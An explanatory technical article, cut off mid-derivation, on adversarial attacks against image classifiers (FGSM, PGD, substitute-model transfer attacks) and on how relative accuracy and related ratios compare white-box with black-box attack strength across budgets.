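# Relative accuracy as a measure of white-box and black-box adversarial attacks, and when the two reach equal strength

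## White-box attacks, substitute-model attacks and relative accuracy

An adversarial attack on a classifier is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes the classifier assign the wrong label. Most of the research concerns neural networks that classify images, where the change is often too slight for a person to notice. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target model's parameters and computes the change from them. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the parameters and must find the change another way, often by building a substitute model and attacking that first. White-box attacks are usually stronger, and relative accuracy is a ratio that measures how much stronger.

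### The loss, its gradient and the budget

A neural-network classifier is a function whose parameters θ are a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights and biases. It takes an image x, a list of pixel values, and returns a probability for each possible label. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly that output fits the true label y. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability on the true label. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, and if it is 0.01, the loss is about 4.6.

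Training adjusts θ to lower the average loss on a fixed set of images. An attacker instead keeps θ fixed and changes the image x to raise the loss until the model predicts another label. To choose these changes, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), which gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. An attacker who has θ can compute this gradient efficiently with backpropagation, the same algorithm that computes the gradients for training, but one without θ cannot.

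An attacker who could change an image without limit could replace it with a different one. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. The two standard norms are ℓ∞, which is the largest change to any single pixel, and ℓ2, which is the Euclidean length of the change, or the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

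Take an image of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 lets the attacker shift every pixel by up to 0.1. Shifting all of them by 0.1 gives a change with an ℓ2 length of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. An ℓ2 budget of 2.8 permits the same change, but it also permits turning only seven pixels from black to white, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. Attackers rarely concentrate the change like this. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) describes both norms as normally producing a faint blur over the whole image. The paper also adds a box constraint, which keeps every pixel within its legal range.

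### FGSM and PGD

The simplest gradient attack comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who treated the loss as a straight-line function in the neighbourhood of x. If δ is the change to the image, then

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + δ · ∇ₓL(θ, x, y)

The attacker wants the δ that makes the last term as large as possible. Under an ℓ∞ budget each pixel can be handled separately, and the best choice is to move it by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. That gives the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

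x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps the direction of each pixel's gradient and discards its size. Suppose an image has two pixels, with gradient (3, −4), and ε is 0.1. FGSM adds 0.1 to the first pixel and subtracts 0.1 from the second, for a predicted rise in the loss of 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. The ℓ2 version, which *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists as the "Fast Gradient L₂" method, divides the gradient by its length before scaling it by ε. Here the length is 5, so the change is (0.06, −0.08) and the predicted rise is 0.5.

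Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the large effect of such faint changes to the number of pixels in an image. If a linear unit has n inputs and its weights have average magnitude m, changing every input by ε in the worst direction moves the output by εmn. The effect on the output therefore grows with n, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. In their tests on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, an ε of 0.25 gave a shallow classifier an error rate of 99.9%.

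*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) makes the point that FGSM was meant to be fast rather than optimal. (The formula in that paper has a minus sign, because it covers targeted attacks, in which the attacker picks a particular wrong label and lowers the loss for it. The attacks here are untargeted: any wrong label will do.) The straight-line approximation holds only near x, and one long step may overshoot the region where the gradient was a good guide. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, replaces the long step with many short ones:

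xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ]

At each step the attacker recomputes the gradient at the current image xₜ and moves every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. If a pixel is then more than ε from its original value, the projection Π moves it back to the limit of the budget. The method is called "descent" because raising the loss is the same as descending the loss with its sign reversed.

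Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from random points inside the budget and found that repeated runs ended at very similar loss values. They took this as evidence for their conjecture that PGD comes close to the best an attacker can do with gradients alone. They also compared PGD with FGSM on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using a network hardened by training on attacked images (adversarial training). With ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale (about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1), FGSM reduced the network's accuracy to 56.1%, seven steps of PGD to 50.0%, and twenty steps to 45.8%. A white-box accuracy figure therefore means little without the method, the number of steps and ε.

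### Attacking through a substitute

Both formulas contain θ, so an attacker without the target's parameters cannot evaluate them. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed a way round this for an attacker who can do no more than submit inputs and read off labels. The attacker trains a substitute on the target's answers and attacks the substitute instead. (Other papers call the substitute a surrogate, and the target an oracle or victim.) The procedure runs as follows:

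1. The attacker collects a small set of inputs of the kind the target handles. For a digit classifier, ten images of each digit would do.
2. The attacker submits these to the target and notes the label that comes back for each.
3. The attacker chooses an architecture suited to the task, such as a convolutional network for images, and trains it on the inputs paired with the target's labels. The true labels play no part, because the aim is to reproduce the target's decisions, including its mistakes.
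4. The attacker creates new inputs from the old ones, adds them to the set and goes back to step 2.
5. After a few rounds, the attacker runs a white-box attack such as FGSM on the substitute.
6. The attacker submits the resulting images to the target.

Step 4 is meant to save queries. An attacker can't ask the target to label every possible input, because 784 pixels with 256 brightness levels each make 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images. Papernot and colleagues tried random noise as extra training input, but the substitutes failed to learn from it. They succeeded by shifting every pixel of each existing input by a fixed amount λ, in the direction given by the sign of the substitute's gradient for the label that the target had assigned. The substitute's output varies fastest along these directions, so a new label from the target is most informative there. Adding the shifted images doubles the set each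 round, from 100 images to 200 to 400. Papernot and colleagues stressed that they wanted to approximate the target's decision boundaries, the surfaces in input space where the label changes, and that high accuracy in the substitute was secondary.

In step 5 the attacker uses the FGSM formula with a single alteration. If θ̂ stands for the substitute's parameters, the attacked image is

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ̂, x, y))

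The rest of the expression is the same as in the white-box case. This kind of attack is called a transfer attack, and it is not guaranteed to work, because an image that the substitute misclassifies may not change the label the target assigns.

In query-based attacks, the other kind of black-box attack, the attacker uses the target's responses instead of a substitute model to decide how to change each image. The taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning*, from the US standards agency NIST (2025), divides these attacks into score-based ones, in which the attacker sees the target's confidence scores, and decision-based ones, in which the attacker sees only the final label. Both ε and the number of queries limit the attacker.

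Papernot and colleagues' substitute procedure sends queries to the target, so whether it counts as a transfer attack or a query-based attack depends on the definition. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, say that a transfer attacker sends the target no queries while generating the adversarial images. By that test the substitute procedure is a transfer attack, because it uses its queries only to train the substitute. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) more strictly describes transfer attacks as needing no interaction with the target at all, which fits only substitutes trained without the target's help.

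### What a black-box attacker may still know

Published black-box attacks differ a good deal in what the attacker knows and can do. Papernot and colleagues' attacker knows neither the target's architecture nor its training data, but can query it for labels. Demontis and colleagues' attacker cannot query the target, but knows how it represents its inputs and can collect a separate data set, ideally from the same source as the target's.

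*Model Extraction and Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks using Switching Power Information* (Li and Merkel, 2021) describes a third kind. The attacker knows the target's full layout, including the number and size of its layers and its activation functions, but not its weights or biases. The attacker trains the substitute on images from the target's own training set, using the labels that the target assigns to them. In some runs, the attacker also has a simulated measure of the power that the target's hardware consumes.

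Many researchers would call this grey-box. NIST defines three levels of access:

- White-box attackers have full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters (settings such as layer sizes that the designer fixes before training).
- Black-box attackers have minimal knowledge or none, though they may be able to query the model.
- Grey-box attackers fall anywhere between. NIST's first example is an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters.

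That example describes Li and Merkel's attacker exactly. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks in computer vision, also classifies this case as grey-box. Li and Merkel acknowledge the term in a footnote and explain that they use "black-box" for any imperfect knowledge of the model. They argue that their assumption is realistic because many applications train or fine-tune a well-known network, such as ResNet-50, on their own data, which leaves only the parameters secret.

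As a working definition that covers all these cases, a black-box attack is one the attacker computes without the target's parameters or gradients. The differences between the cases still matter when comparing results. An attacker who knows the architecture can build a substitute with the same layers. Each weight in the substitute then corresponds to one in the target, so one can measure the distance between the two sets of weights. If the substitute has different layers, the weights don't correspond in this way, and "close parameters" has no obvious meaning.

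### Relative accuracy

Three quantities are enough to compare the two attacks. Clean accuracy, A, is the share of unmodified test inputs that the target classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after the attacker has changed them. Relative accuracy, R, is the second divided by the first:

R = adversarial accuracy / clean accuracy

A lower R means a stronger attack. If R is 1, the attack has not changed the target's accuracy, and if R is 0, the target gets every attacked input wrong.

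Li and Merkel use this ratio to compare white-box and substitute-model attacks. They attack one target twice with FGSM, once with the target's own gradients and once with the substitute's, and compute R for each. The target does the classifying in both cases, and only the model that supplied the gradients differs. They report that the two values get closer as the substitute trains on more of the target's answers.

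Suppose a target has a clean accuracy of 0.90. On a thousand test images it gets 900 right. A white-box attack within some budget ε reduces that to 180, an adversarial accuracy of 0.18. A black-box attack on the same images, by the same method and within the same ε, leaves 360 right, or 0.36. Then

R (white-box) = 0.18 / 0.90 = 0.20

R (black-box) = 0.36 / 0.90 = 0.40

Both attacks do serious harm. The white-box attack reduces the target's accuracy to a fifth of its normal level and the black-box attack reduces it to two fifths, so the target is correct twice as often under the black-box attack.

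Such gaps occur in real experiments. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Seven-step PGD reduced this to 50.0% (R about 0.57) when it used the network's own gradients, and to 64.2% (R about 0.74) when it was computed on an independently trained copy. The transferred attack was much weaker even though the copy had the same architecture and the same kind of training.

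If θ̂ equals θ, the two FGSM formulas are the same, so they produce identical attacked images and both values of R are 0.20. An attacker who trains a substitute almost never recovers θ exactly. What weaker condition would lower R from 0.40 to 0.20?

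## What relative accuracy measures, and when it misleads

The gap between 0.40 and 0.20 can narrow because the substitute now approximates the target more closely. It can also narrow because ε is too small for either attack to work, or so large that almost any change to the image would cause an error. Relative accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

### One target or several

On a single target, dividing by clean accuracy can't change which attack looks stronger. Both attacks have the same denominator, A, so the attack with the lower adversarial accuracy also has the lower R. The ratio between the two attacks stays the same too, though the difference changes. With A = 0.90, adversarial accuracies of 0.36 and 0.18 give R values of 0.40 and 0.20, so the first is still twice the second, but the difference grows from 0.18 to 0.20.

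Dividing by clean accuracy matters when the targets' clean accuracies differ. Suppose an attack reduces one target's accuracy from 0.95 to 0.57 and another's from 0.70 to 0.49. The first target is still right more often, but its R is 0.57/0.95 = 0.60, while the second's is 0.49/0.70 = 0.70, so the second has kept a larger share of its clean accuracy. Someone choosing a classifier to run under attack would want the first target, but someone measuring the attack's effect would use R, because the first target was already more accurate before the attack.

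*Adversarial Metric Attack and Defense for Person Re-identification* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports such a reversal. A re-identification system ranks a gallery of photographs by how likely each is to show the same person as a given photograph. The usual score is mean average precision (mAP), which is high when the right photographs come near the top. Without an attack, a system named Mancs scored 72.89 out of 100 and a system named HACNN scored 64.44. Under FGSM images computed on a substitute model, they scored 42.87 and 41.42. To account for the difference in clean scores, Bai and colleagues divided adversarial mAP by clean mAP. The ratio is 0.59 for Mancs and 0.64 for HACNN, so HACNN is more robust by this measure.

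Both R and the mAP ratio are undefined when the clean score is zero, and they mislead when it is low. For example, a ten-class classifier with a clean accuracy of 0.12 is barely better than guessing. An attack that lowers its accuracy to 0.10, the level of guessing, gives R = 0.10/0.12 = 0.83, which makes the classifier look robust.

### Relative accuracy and attack success rate

Many papers report an attack success rate (ASR) instead of an accuracy. If ASR is the share of initially correct answers that the attack makes wrong, R is only approximately 1 − ASR, because a perturbation sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one.

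Let r be the share of initially wrong inputs that the perturbation happens to correct. Correct answers under attack come from two groups. Of the share A that the target first classified correctly, a fraction 1 − ASR stays correct. Of the share 1 − A that it first got wrong, a fraction r becomes correct. So

adversarial accuracy = A(1 − ASR) + r(1 − A)

and dividing by A gives

R = (1 − ASR) + r(1 − A)/A

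If r is 0.20 for the black-box attack with A = 0.90 and R = 0.40, the last term is 0.20 × 0.10/0.90 = 0.022, so 1 − ASR is 0.378 and ASR is 0.622. Of the thousand images, the target first classified 900 correctly, and 340 of those stay correct under the attack. The attack also corrects 20 of the 100 images that the target first got wrong, so the target classifies 360 correctly in total.

The correction is small here because the target is accurate. With A = 0.50, the same r would add 0.20 to R, and R can exceed 1 if an attack corrects more images than it spoils. The correction may also differ between the two attacks. A small white-box step raises the target's own loss on the true label, so it should rarely correct a mistake. A black-box step computed on a substitute model isn't guaranteed to raise that loss. If r is higher for the black-box attack, the gap in R is slightly wider than the gap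 in ASR.

Comparing R with published success rates takes care, because papers define ASR differently. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, count only inputs that the target first classified correctly, as in the formula above. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, note that this requirement is common but not universal. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, set out three definitions of an adversarial example:

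- The model's prediction changes, whatever the truth.
- The prediction is wrong for the changed input.
- The prediction differs from the true label of the original input.

They add that the three nearly coincide when the classifier is accurate and the perturbation is too small to alter the true class.

On the thousand images, Dong and colleagues' ASR is 560/900 = 0.62. Counting every wrong output over the whole set, including those that were wrong before the attack, gives an ASR of 640/1000 = 0.64. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) count every change of prediction, because robust accuracy depends partly on the model's accuracy before the attack. But clean accuracy also affects their ASR, since it counts the 20 corrected images as successes, along with any image that moves from one wrong label to another. Here it would be between 0.58 and 0.66. They note that it equals one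 minus robust accuracy when clean accuracy is 100%.

These differences are small for a target that is 90% accurate but can be very large for an inaccurate one. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) tested seven classifiers on four sets of medical images, counting every wrong output as a success. The classifiers had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, with no further training on the medical images. Six transfer attacks all had an average ASR between 80.5% and 81.4%. Among the transformer models, ASR had a correlation of only 0.01 with the ℓ2 size of the perturbation, although the budgets ranged from 2/255 to 32/255. Curl and colleagues conclude that ASR is an inadequate measure by itself. A simpler explanation would be that the models already misclassified most of the unmodified images, which would make ASR high and flat whatever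 the attack. Deciding between the two explanations requires clean accuracy, which both R and Dong and colleagues' ASR take into account.

### Other ways to measure the gap

Instead of listing two values of R, one can ask how much of the white-box damage the black-box attacker achieves:

share of damage = (1 − R_black)/(1 − R_white)

If relative accuracy is 0.40 under the black-box attack and 0.20 under the white-box attack, the black-box attack causes (1 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.60/0.80 = 0.75 of the white-box attack's relative loss in accuracy. Multiplying the numerator and denominator by the clean accuracy A gives (A − a_b)/(A − a_w), where a_b and a_w are the adversarial accuracies under the black-box and white-box attacks, so this share is also the ratio of the two absolute losses in accuracy. The share is undefined when the white-box attack does not reduce accuracy and unstable when it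 reduces accuracy very little.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, use a different ratio:

γ = (a_b − a_w)/a_w

γ equals R_black/R_white − 1, since A cancels. In the running example, γ is (0.36 − 0.18)/0.18 = 1, so the black-box attack leaves twice as many correct answers as the white-box attack. A γ of zero means equal strength, and a negative value means that the black-box attack is stronger. Zhang and colleagues compared targets trained from scratch with targets fine-tuned from another model. The fine-tuned targets withstood white-box attacks better, so black-box accuracy alone would not have separated general robustness from how well attacks transfer. Zhang and colleagues attack only inputs that the target first classified correctly, so their adversarial accuracies equal 1 − ASR.

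γ breaks down when the white-box attack is very strong, because a_w is then close to zero. Bai and colleagues' mAP scores show how badly, if one puts them into the same formula. Their target was a ResNet-50 with a clean mAP of 67.72, and one of their substitutes was a DenseNet-121. Under iterative FGSM, a close relative of PGD, the target scored 0.178 in the white-box case and 22.43 in the black-box case, so γ is 125. A variant with momentum, in which each step keeps part of the direction of earlier steps, gave 0.315 and 18.12, so γ is 57. Most of that fall comes from the change in the white-box score, from 0.178 to 0.315, which hardly matters in practice. The share of damage moves only from 0.67 to 0.74.

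A 2026 measure starts from success rates. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, divide the transfer success rate (TASR) by the white-box success rate on the same target (WASR):

nTASR = TASR/WASR

They introduced nTASR because a low TASR may mean only that the target resists every attack. Their ASR counts every wrong output, so on the thousand images nTASR would be 0.64/0.82 = 0.78, a little above the 0.75 share of damage. The two measures are equal if the evaluation includes only inputs that the target first classified correctly, which is how Wang and colleagues evaluate their attacks. They report nTASR only where WASR is not zero, but a small WASR is also a problem. If the white-box attack succeeds on 10 of 500 images, one more transferred image raises nTASR by 0.1.

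Besides R, Li and Merkel measure transferability, the conditional probability that an attack changes the target's label on an image, given that both models first classify the image correctly and the attack fools the substitute on it. If both models classify 850 images correctly, and the attack fools the substitute on 800 of them and the target on 520 of those 800, the transferability is 520/800 = 0.65.

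Transferability measures how often images that fool the substitute also fool the target, so it can be high even when the attack is almost harmless. If the attack fools the substitute on only ten images and nine of them also fool the target, transferability is 0.90, but the target's accuracy has hardly changed and R is about 0.99. Unlike transferability, R also depends on how often the attack fools the substitute. Transferability is undefined if the attack never fools the substitute, and at small ε it is calculated from very few images.

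### Budgets at which the gap closes by itself

At ε = 0 the attacker changes nothing, so the white-box and black-box values of R are both 1. Li and Merkel attacked all 10,000 MNIST test images with FGSM at values of ε from 0 to 1. Both values of R were very close to 1 at the low end and first changed noticeably at ε = 0.01. Below that point, any substitute model would give matching values.

The ratios also converge when the budget is large. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier then gives every image the same label, which is right a tenth of the time with ten balanced classes, so R is 0.10/0.90 = 0.11. A white-box attacker can do better by steering each image away from its own class, and may reach R = 0. But a black-box attacker can grey the images without knowing anything about the target, so the gap in R between the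 two is at most 0.11.

Errors also become meaningless at such budgets. Carlini and colleagues explain that the usual definition of an adversarial example assumes that a small change does not alter an image's true class, but an image reduced to a grey square no longer has one.

Invented figures for a target with a clean accuracy of 0.90 show how the measures behave across budgets:

| | Small ε | Medium ε | Large ε |
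|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, white-box attack | 0.890 | 0.180 | 0.100 |
| Accuracy, black-box attack | 0.895 | 0.360 | 0.120 |
| Accuracy, random noise | 0.900 | 0.860 | 0.150 |
| R (white-box) | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| R (black-box) | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| γ | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Share of damage, black-box attack | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Share of damage, random noise | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

The two values of R are nearly equal at both the small and the large budget. At the small budget, γ is close to zero even though the black-box attack does only half as much damage as the white-box attack. The share of damage reflects this difference, but it is misleading at the large budget, where it rises to 0.98. Random noise scores 0.94 there, so the black-box attacker's substitute has contributed very little.

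### The dispute over 16/255

Wang and colleagues argue that this problem affects ordinary research. Researchers testing transfer attacks on ImageNet models have commonly used an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, about 0.06 on the 0-to-1 scale, and counted any wrong label as a success. They say a perturbation that large may disrupt the image's content and so fool many models that share no particular weakness.

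Attacks were computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 and then applied to three other architectures. At 16/255 the strongest attack, OPS, which was designed for transfer, had an average success rate of 71.9%. At 4/255 its average was 14.3%, though it still succeeded on 96.4% of images against the ResNet-50 itself.

The drop is large, but it does not prove that distortion was responsible at 16/255. A perturbation along a direction that the models share would also fool fewer of them if it were four times smaller. In Wang and colleagues' own results, plain PGD with the same 16/255 budget and the same targets transferred only 6.2% of the time. Size alone was therefore not enough to fool these models, which is evidence against the simplest version of their argument. Some perturbations may still be more disruptive than others of equal size, which is a reason to test for distortion directly.

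Other researchers have moved to smaller budgets for a different reason. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) says they moved from 16/255 to 8/255 and 4/255 because 16/255 has become relatively easy for strong attacks, and it uses 4/255 as its main setting. Djilani and colleagues also use 4/255. But *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* keeps 16/255 as common practice, so success rates from recent papers are often not comparable.

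### Controls for distortion

Measuring R at many budgets is the most informative control. Dong and colleagues plot accuracy against the budget ε because they found that which of two defences is more accurate under the same attack can depend on ε. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) treats such a curve as the main tool for evaluating robustness. It computes the curve with minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify each image. The accuracy at any ε is then the share of images that need a change larger than ε.

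Plotting a curve for each attack lets us compare budgets as well as accuracies. If the white-box attack reaches R = 0.40 at ε = 0.05 and the black-box attack reaches it at ε = 0.10, the black-box attacker needs twice the budget for the same effect. This comparison remains useful where the curves are steep and a small change in ε would greatly change the gap in R between them.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes summarising an accuracy curve by the area under it, with a smaller area meaning a stronger attack. The result depends on where the curve stops. If the curves for two attacks extend far into the range where accuracy is near zero, that range adds almost nothing to either area, and if the areas are averaged over the full width, their difference shrinks towards zero.

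A third curve, for random noise of the same size, gives the damage that requires no knowledge of any model. One can then measure both attacks from the accuracy under noise, a_n, instead of from clean accuracy:

share of damage beyond noise = (a_n − a_b)/(a_n − a_w)

In the table's medium column, the corrected value is 0.50/0.68 = 0.74, almost the same as the uncorrected 0.75. In the large column, it is 0.03/0.05 = 0.60, well below the uncorrected 0.98. Noise is an imperfect comparison because a transferred perturbation usually has more structure and may disrupt an image more. A stricter comparison adds the perturbation computed for one image to a different image, which keeps the structure but removes the match between perturbation and image.

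Targeted attacks provide another test, since generic distortion is unlikely to produce one particular wrong label. Wang and colleagues found that at 16/255, OPS produced the chosen label on the ResNet-50 100% of the time and PGD 99.4% of the time. On the other architectures, OPS did so only 11.7% of the time and PGD never did. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that forcing a chosen label takes only modestly more distortion than causing any error, and that the difference shrinks as images get larger. The distortion limit is therefore probably not the main reason targeted attacks fail on the other architectures.

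A low targeted transfer rate is still ambiguous, because two models may share a direction that leads away from the true class but disagree about which wrong class lies there. An untargeted attack would then transfer because of that shared direction rather than distortion. A high targeted rate is much easier to interpret, because distortion is very unlikely to produce it.

Finally, one can restrict the test to inputs that every model classifies correctly before the attack, as Wang and colleagues do with 500 images. A is then 1, the correction term disappears, and R equals 1 − ASR. However, these are the easier images, and adding another model to the comparison changes the set. An R from such a subset should not be compared with an R from a full test set.

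### Sampling error and averages

An accuracy p measured on n images has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.5 and n = 10,000, this is half a percentage point, and a 95% confidence interval extends about one point either way. With 500 images, the standard error is 2.2 points. Relative accuracy R divides the measured accuracy by the clean accuracy A, so if A is 0.90 and treated as fixed, the standard error of R is about a ninth larger.

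Comparing two attacks on the same images is more precise than these figures suggest. Images that survive both attacks, or neither, contribute nothing to the difference in accuracy. Let b be the number of images that the target gets right only under the black-box attack, and c the number it gets right only under the white-box attack. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of

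√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose that 1,800 of 10,000 images survive the white-box attack and 1,850 survive the black-box attack. Of these, 150 survive only the black-box attack (b) and 100 survive only the white-box attack (c). The difference in accuracy is 0.5 points with a standard error of 0.16 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of images would give a standard error of 0.55 points and show no reliable difference.

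A small enough test will miss almost any gap between the attacks, so failing to find a difference is not evidence that they are equally strong. To support a claim of equality, a study must choose a margin in advance, say 0.02 in R, and show that the confidence interval for the gap lies wholly inside it. The formula accounts only for variation from the choice of test images. R would also change if the substitute were trained from another random start, and measuring that variation requires repeated training runs.

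When repeated runs produce targets with different clean accuracies, the average of their ratios is not the ratio of their averages. Suppose one target falls from 0.90 to 0.18 (R = 0.20) and a badly trained one falls from 0.30 to 0.15 (R = 0.50). The average of the ratios is 0.35, but the average adversarial accuracy divided by the average clean accuracy is 0.165/0.60 = 0.275. The ratio of averages weights targets by their clean accuracy instead of equally. The choice matters far more for γ. If a_b is 0.36 in two runs and a_w is 0.18 in one and 0.01 in the other, γ is 1 and 35, which average 18, but γ calculated from the average accuracies is 2.8.

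Relative accuracy can also mislead when it is averaged over attack methods. *RobustBench* (2020) defines robust accuracy as the share of inputs a model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation, so any single attack gives only an upper bound. It repeats Carlini's criticism of an earlier benchmark for averaging over attacks instead of taking the worst case. If two white-box attacks each leave 300 of 900 images correct but only 100 stay correct under both, the average R is 0.33 and the worst-case R is 0.11. The worst case suits a white-box attacker, who can try both methods on the target's own parameters and keep whichever works. A transfer attacker who can't query the target can't tell which of two adversarial images will succeed, so taking the worst case for the black-box attack as well would assume information from the target that the attacker doesn't have.

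## Theory: how the gap depends on parameters, functions and gradients

A substitute without the target's exact parameters may still resemble the target in its parameters, outputs or input gradients. It can be close in one and far off in another. Only the gradients appear in the attack formulas, so it is easiest to start from them and work back to the parameters.

### Three kinds of closeness

For two models with the same layers, parameter distance is the length of the difference between their lists of parameters, ‖θ̂ − θ‖. Li and Merkel measured such distances between weights.

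Agreement in output can be measured without comparing the models' internals. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) defines fidelity as the probability that two models give similar outputs on an input drawn from a stated distribution, and counts outputs as similar when their top labels match. A fidelity of 0.95 on test images therefore means that the substitute gives the same label as the target on 95% of them, whether or not that label is correct. Functional equivalence is the limiting case, in which the two models give the same output on every possible input.

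Gradient alignment is the cosine of the angle between the two models' input gradients. It is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Equal parameters give equal functions, and equal functions have equal gradients. The reverse doesn't hold, and high fidelity doesn't guarantee aligned gradients. Suppose two pixels are equally bright in every real image, and the target's score depends only on the first pixel while the substitute's depends in the same way only on the second. The labels agree on every real image, so fidelity is 1. But the gradients are at right angles, and an attack computed on the substitute changes only the second pixel, which has no effect on the target.

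The two models in this example disagree only on images where the pixels differ, and the attack creates such images, so fidelity on natural images is not enough to ensure that adversarial examples transfer. Jagielski and colleagues say that higher fidelity makes more adversarial examples transfer, but that an attacker with this aim would care about fidelity on perturbed inputs.

Gradients can also be aligned when the outputs disagree. Adding a large constant to the score of a linear classifier with two labels makes it give every image the same label. On balanced data, the shifted classifier's fidelity to the original is only 0.5, but its loss gradient has the same direction as the original's at every image. An attack computed on the shifted classifier is therefore as strong as the white-box attack.

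### The ratio for an ℓ2 budget

Demontis and colleagues measure a transferred attack by the loss it causes in the target, using the same linear approximation as FGSM. Here g is the target's input gradient at x, and ĝ is the substitute's. A change δ to x raises the target's loss by about δ · g.

Under an ℓ2 budget, a white-box attacker achieves the largest rise by moving the image a distance ε along g:

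white-box rise = ε (g/‖g‖) · g = ε‖g‖

A black-box attacker moves it the same distance along ĝ:

black-box rise = ε (ĝ/‖ĝ‖) · g

Dividing the second by the first gives

ρ = (ĝ · g) / (‖ĝ‖ ‖g‖)

This cosine is the gradient alignment. If it is 0.6, the black-box attack raises the target's loss 60% as much as the white-box attack does. If it is negative, the black-box attack lowers the loss and makes the target more confident in the right answer.

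The length of the substitute's gradient ĝ cancels from the ratio, so a substitute whose gradients are a thousand times too small works as well as any other if they point in the right direction. The length of the target's gradient g also cancels, but the damage still scales with it. Demontis and colleagues therefore treat it as a separate factor that makes some targets more vulnerable than others, whatever the substitute.

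Even a modest cosine can be hard to achieve. Two random directions in a space of 784 pixels have a cosine of typical size 1/√784, or about 0.04, so a cosine of 0.3 is far above chance, though it gives the attacker less than a third of the white-box rise.

The straight-line approximation can hold even for larger changes if the loss has little curvature. Demontis and colleagues give the example of strongly regularised models, whose training penalised large weights or other complexity.

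### The ratio for an ℓ∞ budget

FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so the cosine is not quite the right measure for it. The black-box attacker moves each pixel by ε · sign(ĝᵢ), and the target's loss rises by

ε Σ sign(ĝᵢ) gᵢ

Where the two signs agree, pixel i adds ε|gᵢ| to the loss. Where they disagree, it subtracts the same amount. The white-box attacker gains ε|gᵢ| at every pixel. Let m be the share of the total Σ|gᵢ| that falls on pixels where the substitute has the wrong sign. The black-box attacker gains on a share 1 − m and loses on a share m, so

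ρ = (1 − m) − m = 1 − 2m

Consider an image of four pixels with these gradients:

g = (0.5, −0.3, 0.15, −0.05)

ĝ = (0.4, −0.2, −0.1, −0.1)

The signs differ only at the third pixel. The absolute values in g add up to 1, and the third pixel contributes 0.15 of that, so m = 0.15 and ρ = 0.70. With ε = 0.1, the white-box attack raises the loss by 0.10 and the black-box attack by 0.07.

For an ℓ2 budget, ĝ · g is 0.25 and the two lengths are 0.469 and 0.604, so ρ is about 0.88. The ℓ2 attack does better than FGSM because it moves each pixel in proportion to ĝ. The substitute's gradient at the third pixel is small, so the ℓ2 attack moves that pixel only slightly in the wrong direction, while FGSM moves it by the full ε.

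FGSM can also match the white-box attack exactly despite a low cosine. With ĝ = (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.9), every sign is right, but the cosine is only 0.25. The number of correct signs isn't a reliable measure either. A wrong sign at the fourth pixel alone would give ρ = 0.90, and one at the first pixel alone would give ρ = 0, although three of the four signs are right in both cases.

### From loss to accuracy

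Relative accuracy depends on labels rather than loss. A linear classifier with two labels, +1 and −1, shows how labels and loss are connected. It gives an image x the score w · x + b, and the sign of the score determines the label. For an image with true label y, the margin is y(w · x + b), which is positive when the classifier is right.

If pixel values have no limits, white-box FGSM lowers the margin by exactly ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Dividing the margin by ‖w‖₁ gives d, the smallest budget that brings the image to the decision boundary. The white-box attack succeeds on every correctly classified image with d below ε.

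An attack computed on another linear classifier lowers the margin by ρε‖w‖₁. The value of ρ is the same for every image, because neither model's weights depend on x. If ρ is positive, the black-box attack succeeds where d is below ρε, so it has the same effect as a white-box attack with a smaller budget:

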